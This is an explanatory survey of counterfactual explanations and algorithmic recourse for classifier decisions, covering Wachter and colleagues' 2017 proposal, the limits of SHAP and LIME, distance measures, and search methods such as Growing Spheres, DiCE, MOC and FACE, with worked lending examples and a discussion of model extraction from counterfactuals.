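# Counterfactual Explanations of Model Decisions and Summaries of Recourse for Whole Populations

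## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation of a computer model's decision about a person states what change to the person's data would have changed the decision, ideally the smallest such change. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrated the idea with a loan applicant who earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan on £45,000. It proposed that organisations routinely attach such explanations to automated decisions. Lending remains the standard example, but the technique also applies to other cases, such as bail decisions and medical risk scores.

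### Models, scores and decisions

The models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". A classifier takes a list of features, which are recorded facts about a case, like income, age or the number of late payments. Most classifiers first turn the features into a single number, the score. A lender, for example, then approves everyone whose score is at or above a threshold.

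*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) distinguishes a model's score from the decision based on it, which are easy to confuse. A lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high estimated chance of default if the interest rate is high enough to cover the risk. Explaining why an applicant's score is low therefore doesn't by itself explain why the lender refused the loan.

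Each possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The points where the score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals. For a refused applicant, a counterfactual is any point on the approval side, that is, an altered version of the input that the model approves.

A counterfactual explanation concerns only a model's inputs and outputs, so finding such a point does not require understanding how the model works. This matters because many models are black boxes, with workings that are either hidden from outsiders or too complex to follow. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues built for their tests had 941 adjustable weights.

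Here is a lender simple enough to check by hand. With all amounts in thousands of pounds, its model computes

score = income + 2 × savings − debt

and the lender approves at 50 or above. Three people apply.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Debt | Score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 3 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| Ben | 28 | 1 | 2 | 28 | 22 |
| Cara | 45 | 2 | 0 | 49 | 1 |

The lender refuses all three, so they are the affected population, which is everyone in the dataset to whom the model gives the unfavourable decision. If Ana's income rose to £50,000 and the rest of her record stayed the same, her score would reach 50. The altered record (50, 3, 6) is a counterfactual, and "with an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. The change, a £10,000 increase in income, is an action. Ana has recourse if she can turn the refusal into an approval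 by changing things within her control.

### Lists of important features

Lenders usually send refused applicants a list of reasons rather than a counterfactual explanation. American law requires them to give the principal reasons for the refusal, and the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, advises in its official interpretation that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so Ana's letter might list only "income" and "savings".

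Many lenders choose the reasons using feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the responsibility for a score. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from a reference case, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages over the possible orders of switching. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the lender's model for inputs close to the applicant's.

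The trouble is that such weights leave the applicant's practical question open. Suppose the two heaviest features in a refusal are income and loan amount. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe, changing one of them might be enough, or it might take both, or even both might not do it. They also construct small cases in which the weights mislead outright. In one, a case has three yes/no features, all present and so all equal to 1, and the decision is positive whenever the score is at least 1:

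score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

SHAP gives A₁, A₂ and A₃ weights of 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest weight but does not affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough to bring the score to 1.

Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is better. But it gives the same weights if the score is A₁ × A₂, which is a different rule. The counterfactual explanations for the two rules differ, as they should, because removing either feature reverses the decision under A₁ × A₂, while both must be removed under the original rule.

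A lending example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates the same point. The paper examines a method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the joint 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either the history or the credit use would have removed the full 4 points. If the lender had the credit-use figure wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

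In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) used SHAP and LIME to list up to four features for each applicant whom a model refused in a public dataset on home-equity credit. With a logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple kind of model, for 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, the applicant could not have won approval by changing any one listed feature alone.

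SHAP and LIME are not responsible for all of the failures in those figures. Of the refused applicants, 22.2% could not win approval by any feasible change, and another 36.8% had to change two or more features together. Changing a single feature could have helped the remaining 41.0%. SHAP listed a useful feature for a little over half of that group, and LIME did so for fewer than one in five. A counterfactual explanation can also help the 36.8%, since it may combine several changes. No explanation can give the 22.2% a feasible way to win approval, but a search for a counterfactual can at least show that there isn't one.

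### How the distance measure decides the advice

"Smallest change" has no meaning until somebody chooses a way to measure change. Ana's case shows how much this choice matters.

The most obvious measure adds up the size of every change in pounds (the L1 or Manhattan distance). Each extra £1,000 of savings adds 2 points to Ana's score, while £1,000 of extra income or repaid debt adds only 1. By this measure, the smallest change she needs is therefore £5,000 more in savings.

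A pound of savings may not be comparable to a pound of income, though. A common correction divides each change by the feature's typical spread, which measures how much applicants differ on that feature. Suppose the spreads are £12,000 for income, £2,000 for savings and £4,000 for debt. Ana's £5,000 change in savings now counts as 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, and the £10,000 change in income counts as 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, so the advice switches to income because it is now the smaller change.

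Straight-line distance (L2, or Euclidean) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones, so the closest counterfactual changes every feature in proportion to its weight in the score. The weights are 1, 2 and −1. If income changes by k, the score rises by k + 4k + k = 6k. This rise has to equal 10, so k is 1.67.

| Measure of change | Nearest counterfactual for Ana | Distance |
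|---|---|---|
| Pounds, added up | savings +£5,000 | 5 |
| Changes divided by spread, added up | income +£10,000 | 0.83 |
| Straight line, in pounds | income +£1,670, savings +£3,330, debt −£1,670 | 4.08 |
| Straight line, divided by spread | income +£8,180, savings +£450, debt −£910 | 0.75 |

The distances are in different units, so they can't be compared across rows. The model and Ana are the same in every row.

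Wachter and colleagues found this problem in real records. Their neural network predicted first-year law school grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average, and they asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, using straight-line distance gave an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4, which is above the usual American four-point scale. Grade averages span a much narrower range of numbers than exam scores, so a large change in grades counted as a small distance. When the researchers divided each change by the standard deviation of that feature, the result was an exam score of 33.0 with the grade average still at 3.3.

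Dividing by the spread solves the problem of units, but it doesn't make distance a measure of difficulty. A wide spread in income means that applicants earn very different amounts, not that any one of them can easily earn more. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives the example of two people who each need another $700 a month, one earning $8,000 and the other $1,200. Every distance in the table above gives both increases the same value, and gives a fall in income the same value as a rise of the same size. Researchers use the word "cost" for a number that represents how hard an action is, and that number is often just one of these distances.

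### What people ask of a counterfactual

Any refused applicant has many counterfactuals, and the literature has settled on a few criteria for choosing among them. A counterfactual must flip the decision (validity). It should also be close to the original record, change few features (sparsity), and be plausible, meaning that it resembles cases in real data. Finally, it should be actionable, meaning that the person could make the change. Cheon and colleagues list typical limits on action: applicants cannot change their age, housing status must be one of the categories on the form, and an applicant who builds a longer account history also gets older.

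Ana cannot have all of this at once. Saving another £5,000 changes only one feature, and she can start without anyone's permission. But £8,000 is 2.5 spreads above her current savings, and the data may include few people with her income and that much saved. An income of £50,000 is less than one spread away and probably quite ordinary among applicants, but it requires a 25% rise, which Ana cannot give herself. The straight-line answer changes her record the least by straight-line distance, but it requires her to do three things. Clearing her debt, perhaps the most natural idea, is not valid, because with no debt she would still score only 46. Paying off half of it from her savings would lower her score to 37, because the model gives a pound of savings twice the weight of a pound of debt.

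Some of the qualities tend to occur together. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), the paper behind a software package of that name, a counterfactual that changes few features also tends to be close to the original. Closeness and validity conflict, because a near neighbour usually gets a similar score. A search method can also favour sparsity directly. In *GeCo* (2021), which presents one such method, adding a penalty for each altered feature stopped the search from changing more features than necessary. *NICE* (2021) describes plausibility as a concept that nobody can measure directly, and reports that some studies find a trade-off between plausibility and sparsity.

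The broadest recent comparison is *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14 methods and 18 datasets in one benchmark and estimates plausibility with a statistical model of how common each kind of case is. No method was best on every quality. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals in the main comparison, but they could fall in regions where real cases are rare. Closeness and plausibility did not always conflict, since PPCEF and CCHVAE, two methods designed to stay near real data, found the next closest counterfactuals.

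Readers may draw conclusions that a counterfactual doesn't support, even when it has every quality on the list. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that $14,000 would have got her the loan and sets out to save the difference over two years. She assumes that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then will not matter. She may also suppose that people like her would get the same advice. None of this follows from the counterfactual, because it all depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which she cannot see.

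Some models used in practice have irregularly shaped boundaries. In a model that Cheon and colleagues trained on consumer-credit data, one applicant who was using 99% of her available credit would have been approved if she had cut that to 66%, but not if she had cut it to 55%. The boundary in Ana's case is simpler, and more income never hurts her. But her counterfactual sits exactly on the threshold, so if her debt grows by £500 while she raises her income to £50,000, the lender will refuse her again.

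### Why anyone wants a statement about everyone refused

Ana needs to know only about her own case, but a lender deciding whether to use a model, or a regulator or auditor who suspects that it treats one group worse than another, needs to know about everyone it affects. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) argues that such people need an overview of the recourse a model offers the whole affected population before the model goes into service, whereas individual explanations help applicants only afterwards. An overview could show that one racial group typically has to change far more than another to win approval, or that a fifth of those refused have no way to win it. A list of every individual counterfactual would contain this information in some sense, but nobody could read it all. Picking a few good individual answers and offering them to everyone doesn't work either.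 For example, £22,000 more income would get Ana, Ben and Cara all approved, but Cara needs only £1,000 more. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with two refused applicants in which the easiest action that works for both is not the easiest for either.

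## The 2017 proposal to explain decisions by the closest different outcome

Before 2017, researchers working on text had explained a model's decision by finding a small change that would reverse it, and researchers working on images had used such changes to fool classifiers. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues combined this work with an older idea in philosophy and applied it to decisions about people.

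### Forerunners

Some firms use classifiers to keep advertisements off pornographic pages, where advertisers don't want them. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, addressed how to explain why such a classifier blocked a particular page. The later journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a set of words such that removing all of them from the page changes its class, but removing only some does not.

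Trying every combination of words would take far too long, so Martens and Provost's search begins by removing each word alone. It then takes the word whose removal moved the score furthest towards the boundary, tries removing it with each other word, and keeps extending the most promising combination. The search needs only the model's scores. For linear models, which add up weighted features as Ana's lender does, Martens and Provost proved that the first set the search finds is as small as possible. There is no such guarantee for more complicated models.

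They tested the method on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With at most 30 words per explanation, they could explain 84% of the test pages for a linear model and 82% for a nonlinear one. The smallest explanations averaged about 15 and 11 words, respectively. One page was labeled "adult" because of six words, including "welcome" and "enter". These words fit the label because adult sites often open with a page asking visitors to confirm their age. A general list of the model's most heavily weighted words needed more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages.

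Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that this work was also about changing a classifier's answer, but pointed out that its method only removes words. The method does not extend easily to a quantity like income, which can go up or down by any amount.

Image researchers had the opposite problem, with a method that handled continuous quantities but produced nothing a person could read. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier mislabel it. The well-known method DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, which is equivalent to looking for the closest counterfactual if distance is measured suitably. But these methods tend to change many pixels by tiny amounts, and the altered images seem to fall slightly outside the range of real ones. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must be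 possible as well as close, and that explanations of image classifiers would need more research.

The phrase "closest possible world" comes from philosophy. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true when the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which I strike it. Other philosophers used such statements to define knowledge. According to the sensitivity condition, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock fails this condition, because they would have believed it was that time whenever they looked.

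Wachter and colleagues adapted the condition, arguing that q explains why S believes p if S would not believe p were q false. Their example is a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, although it has no bearing on whether the trust is deserved. A counterfactual explanation works the same way, with the classifier in place of the believer. "With an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan" describes the lender's model, and it can be true even if income has nothing to do with repaying loans.

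### The objective and the search

To find the closest counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues set up this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's record, x′ the altered record, f(x′) the model's score for it, y′ the score the person wants, and d the distance between the two records. The squared term penalises missing the target score, and λ sets how strongly. The search holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data, the reverse of ordinary training.

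In practice the maximisation over λ is just a matter of raising it step by step:

1. Start from random values for x′.
2. Keep λ fixed and adjust x′ until the total is as small as the search can make it.
3. If the score is still too far from y′, raise λ and solve again.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result.

The search uses several random starts because it can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than those nearby but worse than some further away. The organisation can offer the other minima as alternative explanations.

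Ana needs 10 more points. Distance here is the sum of the changes to her features, each divided by that feature's spread. With λ at 0.004, the search leaves her record alone, because any change would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. At 0.01 it raises her income by £5,830, at 0.1 by £9,580 and at 1 by £9,960. The increase never quite reaches the £10,000 she needs, so whoever runs the search must aim slightly above the threshold or accept a small miss, which still means a refusal if the threshold is hard.

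The person who receives a counterfactual explanation needs no access to the model's internals, but the search that Wachter and colleagues ran to find one did. It used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks that follows gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input changes. Computing gradients normally requires the model itself, and a decision tree has no useful ones because its score stays flat and then jumps. A different search could minimise the same objective without gradients, because the objective contains only the model's output. Many later writers describe the 2017 method as model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model using only the model's outputs. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), for example, presents it as needing no access to the model's internals. The older word-removal method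 was closer to model-agnostic in this respect than the 2017 one.

### Law students and diabetes risk

In the law-school test from the previous section, plain straight-line distance caused problems with race as well as grades. The dataset codes race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search could return any number. Each entry below gives race, grade average and exam score, and the last three columns show the values that would have given the student an average prediction.

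| Student | Original record | Plain straight-line distance | Same, with race held to 0 or 1 | L1 distance with rescaling, race held to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white, 3.1, 39.0 | 0.3, 3.0, 39.0 | white, 1.5, 38.4 | white, 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 | white, 3.7, 48.0 | 0.9, 3.5, 47.9 | white, −1.6, 45.9 | white, 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | black, 3.3, 28.0 | −0.3, 3.5, 28.1 | white, 5.3, 28.9 | white, 3.3, 33.5 |
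| 4 | black, 2.4, 28.5 | −0.4, 2.6, 28.6 | white, 4.8, 29.4 | white, 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 | white, 2.7, 18.3 | −1.0, 2.9, 18.4 | white, 8.4, 20.6 | white, 2.7, 34.9 |

With plain distance, the search returned values of 0.9 and −1.0 for race, which are meaningless because race is coded as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and kept the closer answer. With race fixed, the search changed grades more, and student 2 ended up with a negative grade average. Dividing each feature's contribution to the distance by the feature's standard deviation brought the grades back to between 2.6 and 3.5.

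Their preferred distance goes a step further. The paper came out in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* in May 2018, and the text revised for the journal keeps the recommendation to add up the changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance from the median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, and the MAD is 10. The standard deviation is about 69, almost entirely because of one rich applicant, and dividing by it would make a £10,000 rise look trivial. Adding up the changes instead of squaring them favours answers that alter few features, and the grades in the table no longer change. If more than half of the records share one value of a yes/no feature, its MAD is zero and the user has to choose another scale.

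Students 1 and 2 had above-average predictions, so their explanations give the lower exam scores that would have brought their predictions down to average. This happens because the method aims for an exact predicted score. Such an explanation may help a student understand the prediction, but it isn't useful as advice.

For the diabetes demonstration, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network on eight facts about women of Pima heritage and searched for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. They used the L1 distance with MAD and kept every value within the range in the training data. Two of the three answers they printed change only the insulin level, to 154.3 for one woman and 169.5 for another, and the third changes insulin and blood glucose. All three produce a score of 0.51. The answers are short and readable, and they resemble the risk factors doctors already cite.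 Eight printed cases from two small networks can only illustrate the method, and the paper did not test whether patients or students understood the answers or could use them.

### Understanding, contesting and altering decisions

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better decision later. They argued that European data protection law required little of this, which other lawyers disputed, and proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway. The explanations would be "unconditional", meaning that people could get them for both good and bad decisions, whether or not a human had taken part in the decision.

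The case that counterfactuals help people contest decisions is the most concrete. A person has the right to correct wrong data, but an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about them and need not say which ones affected the decision. If a counterfactual mentions income, they can start by checking that record. But if the record of Ana's income is correct and the record of her savings is wrong, an explanation about income won't lead her to the mistake. This is one reason the paper recommends giving several different counterfactuals.

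A counterfactual explanation can help a person change a lender's future decision only if the model stays the same until they reapply, the lender keeps using the old model for them, or the lender promises by contract to honour the stated terms for a set period. The person's other features must also stay the same while they change the one in question.

The paper's claim to need no causal model is weakest on that last condition, because the search treats every feature as free to change independently. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by noting that a typing mistake in one field doesn't cause a mistake in the next, so independence is a sensible assumption for someone checking a file. This defence works for contesting a decision, but not for somebody who changes career to earn more and resets their years in the job. They concede that such dependencies may undermine the paper's advice.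 Critics made this a central objection from 2019 onwards.

### Trade secrets and copied models

Companies resist explaining their models partly because the models are valuable. Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals are less likely than fuller disclosure to reveal trade secrets, since each one shows only how a few facts affected one decision.

These explanations can reveal the lender's model. Suppose the lender writes to Ana, Ben and Cara to say what income would have got each of them the loan. The three altered records, in thousands of pounds of income, savings and debt, are (50, 3, 6), (50, 1, 2) and (46, 2, 0). All three lie on the decision boundary, and three points that are not in a line fix a plane. If the applicants compare letters and guess that the model is linear, they can therefore work out the lender's entire rule: income + 2 × savings − debt must reach 50. If the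 lender instead chose the closest altered record by straight-line distance in pounds, Ana's letter alone would be enough to work out the rule, because the changes it suggested would be in proportion to the model's weights.

Counterfactuals also reveal curved boundaries, but more slowly. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the straight line from a case to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle, so each counterfactual reveals the boundary's slope at that point as well as its position. If the approval region is convex (has no dents), the copy's expected error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is a large number of counterfactuals and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features and 32 times as many with eleven.

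Experiments on real datasets suggest that an attacker needs far fewer queries to make a useful copy of a model than a perfect one. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained neural networks on public data about income, reoffending and credit-card default, then trained copies on the networks' decisions and counterfactuals. The copies agreed with the originals on about 90% of cases or more after 250 queries, and on 92% to 99% after 1,000. On the income data, a copy trained on some 8,000 decisions without counterfactuals agreed with the original on only 81% of cases. Knowing the network's design helped the attacker little, but knowing what typical records look like helped a good deal. Without that knowledge, agreement on the income data after 1,000 queries was 84% to 86%.

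The 2017 paper recommends giving several counterfactuals per query to help the applicant, but doing so made the copies of the model even better. Later attacks need fewer queries. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes one, DualCF, which trains the copy on pairs of counterfactuals from opposite sides of the decision boundary.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) show in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that an attacker can make a provably perfect copy of a decision tree or a random forest, which combines many trees. The attacker treats the space of possible applicants as a box and asks for the counterfactual closest to its centre. If there is one, the attacker cuts the box at that point and repeats the question in each part. If there is none, everyone in the box gets the same decision. The copy is complete when no boxes remain to check.

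The secrecy claim is reasonable for occasional letters about a complex model but weak for an open service. The attackers in these studies chose their own queries to the model, often hundreds of them, and could sometimes restrict the answers to a chosen region. A refused applicant gets one letter about one record, which reveals very little about a complicated model. Wachter and colleagues made their claim conditional on reasonable limits on the number of counterfactuals, but they also suggested an automated service through which people or auditors could request them, which is close to what the attacks require. Limits per person may not help much, since, as Aïvodji and colleagues note, an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

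Some people copy models for legitimate reasons. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could pool their answers to estimate their chances before applying, which would help because applying for a credit card can itself lower a credit score. Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, build copies so that outside auditors can check how an opaque system treats different groups.

Single explanations are badly suited to that job. In the law-school table, for example, the counterfactuals for both black students change their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race. The white students' counterfactuals leave race unchanged, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistical analysis was probably the best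 way to find systematic bias. An auditor with a good copy can run that analysis without the lender's cooperation, provided the copy is as accurate for small groups as for large ones.

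## Search methods that need only a model's outputs, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals by following gradients, which suited neural networks that the searcher could look inside. Many models that make decisions about people aren't neural networks, and many people who want an explanation can't look inside the model. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers developed several ways to search without gradients.

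### Where gradients fail

Suppose a decision tree gives everyone with an income below £45,000 a score of 0.3 and everyone else 0.7. Ana's income is £40,000, and an extra £1 or even £1,000 would not change her score. The gradient is therefore zero and gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow. A random forest's score has more steps but is still flat between them.

Categorical features cause a different problem, because there is nothing halfway between renting and owning a home. Running a separate search for each value, as Wachter and colleagues did with race, is easy for one yes/no feature, but five features with four categories each would require 1,024 searches.

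Sometimes the searcher can only send cases to the model and read its outputs. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic tool without knowing what model it contains or which patients' data it was trained on. If the tool returns a smooth score, the doctor could estimate gradients by making many tiny changes to a case, but such changes almost never alter the output of a tool that returns only "ill" or "healthy".

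### Sampling outward from one record

Laugel and colleagues' method, Growing Spheres, needs only the model's decisions and the one record to explain. After scaling all features to the same range, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random points very close to the record and ask the model to classify them.
2. If any of them gets the other decision, halve the radius and draw again, until none does.
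3. Draw 10,000 points in a thin shell just outside that radius, then in the next shell, and so on until a point gets the other decision. Keep the closest such point.
4. Return the feature that changed least to its original value. If the decision is still different, do the same with the next smallest change. Stop when the old decision comes back, and report the last point that worked.

The fourth step removes needless changes, but it never enlarges one change to make another unnecessary. Suppose the closest point found for Ana has £8,400 more income, £500 more savings and £800 less debt, which gives her a score of 50.2. The method first tries undoing the debt change, which is the smallest when each change is divided by the spread used earlier. That lowers the score to 49.4, so the method stops and recommends all three changes. A £10,000 rise in income alone would have been enough, and that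 point is only slightly further away.

Any point that Growing Spheres returns flips the decision, but it may not be the closest such point, because random sampling can miss a nearer part of the boundary. This problem gets worse with more features. With hundreds of features, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to a flat boundary, so the first point found beyond it is usually several times further away than the nearest one.

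The method also uses many queries. Laugel and colleagues set the thickness of each shell to 0.001, so reaching a boundary 0.1 away takes about 100 shells and a million queries. A company can run that many on its own model, but an outsider who pays for each query or faces a daily limit probably can't.

In one test, a random forest used 58 features to predict whether online news articles would be widely shared. None of the 11,893 explanations changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer. In another test, the model distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s, and no explanation changed more than 62 of the 784 pixels. But the altered images were not proper digits. Laugel and colleagues thought a person would probably still read one altered 9 as a noisy 9, although the model now classified it as an 8. They accepted such results because they wanted to explain the model, whether or not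 its behaviour made sense, but an unrealistic answer is no use to someone seeking advice.

### Several answers at once

A single counterfactual may happen to suggest something the person cannot do. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, searches for a whole set of answers that differ from one another. It comes from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019). In the notation of *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023), the search for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k is:

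minimise (1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired decision y, and the second penalises distance from the original record x. The third rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a k × k table of similarities. The entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them). The determinant is zero if any two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move far apart. With only two counterfactuals, whose similarity is s, it equals 1 − s².

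Ana could be given either of two pairs of answers, with distances again calculated by dividing each change by its spread and adding up the results. The first pair raises her income by £10,000 or by £10,500. These answers are only 0.04 apart, so the determinant is 0.08. The second pair raises her income by £10,000 or her savings by £5,000. These are 3.33 apart, so the determinant is 0.95. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives the default settings as λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, which produce totals of 0.35 for the first pair and −0.11 for the second. DiCE therefore selects the second pair, which has the lower total, although saving £5,000 is a much larger change by this measure than either increase in income.

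The original version of DiCE needs gradients, although some papers call it model-agnostic. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) notes that users typically optimise the objective with Adam, the gradient-based algorithm that Wachter and colleagues used. The DiCE software later added versions that need only the model's outputs, which sample at random, run a genetic algorithm or pick out real records.

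DiCE doesn't guarantee that every counterfactual in a set gets the desired decision from the model, because its objective also rewards variety and closeness to the original input, and these can outweigh a missed decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* reports that all of DiCE's counterfactuals got the desired decision on two lending datasets. On hospital triage data, the share that did ranged from 99% down to 68% across five settings.

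An objective like DiCE's also requires someone to set the weights before seeing the available options. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) introduced MOC, a method that avoids this by keeping four goals separate. The goals are to bring the prediction into the desired range, keep the change small, alter few features and stay close to a real case. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates.

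The table gives three ways for Ana to reach a score of 50. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Change | Size of change | Features changed | Distance to nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +£10,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Income +£8,180, savings +£450, debt −£910 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Savings +£5,000 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

The income change dominates the savings change, since both alter one feature and the income change is better on the other two measures. It doesn't dominate the combined change, because the combined change is closer to a real case. The Pareto set contains the income change and the combined change, and Ana can choose between them.

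MOC finds such a set with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 20 random variations on the record. In each generation, it mixes the feature values of promising candidates, alters some values at random and occasionally restores an original one. It then keeps the candidates that do best on the domination test, favouring those that differ from the rest. Dandl and colleagues ran it for 175 generations in their tests, or roughly 3,500 queries. The software described in *counterfactuals* returns every non-dominated candidate from any generation.

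Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months. A model trained on German credit data gave her a 41% probability of being a good risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, of which 82 raised that probability to at least 50%. All of them shortened the loan, and most also reduced the amount. This consistency is useful evidence about the model, but Dandl and colleagues left open how a person should choose among the candidates.

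In a comparison on ten datasets, MOC's counterfactuals dominated all of DiCE's. They did less well against a method for linear models that uses integer programming, an exact optimisation technique. On one dataset they dominated only 31% of that method's counterfactuals, which often changed the record less. The comparison favoured MOC because it scored every method on the four goals that MOC optimises, and because MOC ran with tuned settings while the other methods used their defaults.

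Like other genetic algorithms, MOC isn't guaranteed to find the best candidates. It can also suggest nonsensical changes unless the user restricts it. For one woman with a high predicted risk of diabetes, it suggested reducing her past pregnancies from 11 to 6.35 and her blood glucose from 120 to about 3. Users can fix features or limit their ranges, but they have to anticipate the problem. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) proposes ranking the goals by priority instead of using domination, so someone must again decide in advance which goals matter most.

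### Staying within reach of real cases

A counterfactual can resemble real cases and still be out of reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, imagine telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salaries, which may be hard unless they first gain skills. Their method, FACE, therefore looks for a route as well as a destination:

1. Treat every record in the training data as a point, and link points that are close together.
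2. Remove links that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger.
3. Give each link a length that increases where data are sparse.
4. Mark as destinations the records that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in well-populated regions.
5. Find the shortest route from the applicant to any destination, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

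In the tests, the length of a link was its ordinary distance multiplied by −log(density), with density on a scale from 0 to 1. A step of length 1 counts as 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and as 4.61 where it is 0.01. FACE can therefore choose a path through the denser region even when it is more than six times as long as the path through the nearly empty one.

FACE guarantees that its answer is a real record that the model approves, and that no shorter route exists in the graph. It needs only one model query per record, but the graph can be very large. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that one widely used implementation stores a value for every pair of records. For 100,000 people that is 10 billion values, so users often keep only a sample of the data, which can remove the best destination or break the route to it.

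FACE may also find no route. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues began with strict settings, which gave no counterfactual, and relaxed them until FACE found one. Intermediate settings gave a good counterfactual, and looser ones gave a bad one. Their other demonstration turned an image of a handwritten 0 into an 8 through a series of real images. Neither test shows that people can follow such routes. Training data usually record many people once each, so a chain of similar people is not evidence that anyone has moved along it.

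FACE can return only existing records. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, instead generate new records with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on real data. The encoder compresses each record into a few numbers, which give its position in a "latent space", and the decoder reconstructs the record from those numbers. Because the decoder has learned to produce records like those in the data, a small move in the latent space should produce another realistic record.

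Their method, C-CHVAE, compresses the applicant's record, shifts the compressed version slightly, decodes it and asks the model for a decision. It tries larger shifts until the decision changes. Formally, it looks for the smallest shift δ for which

f(decode(encode(x) + δ), fixed features) ≠ f(x)

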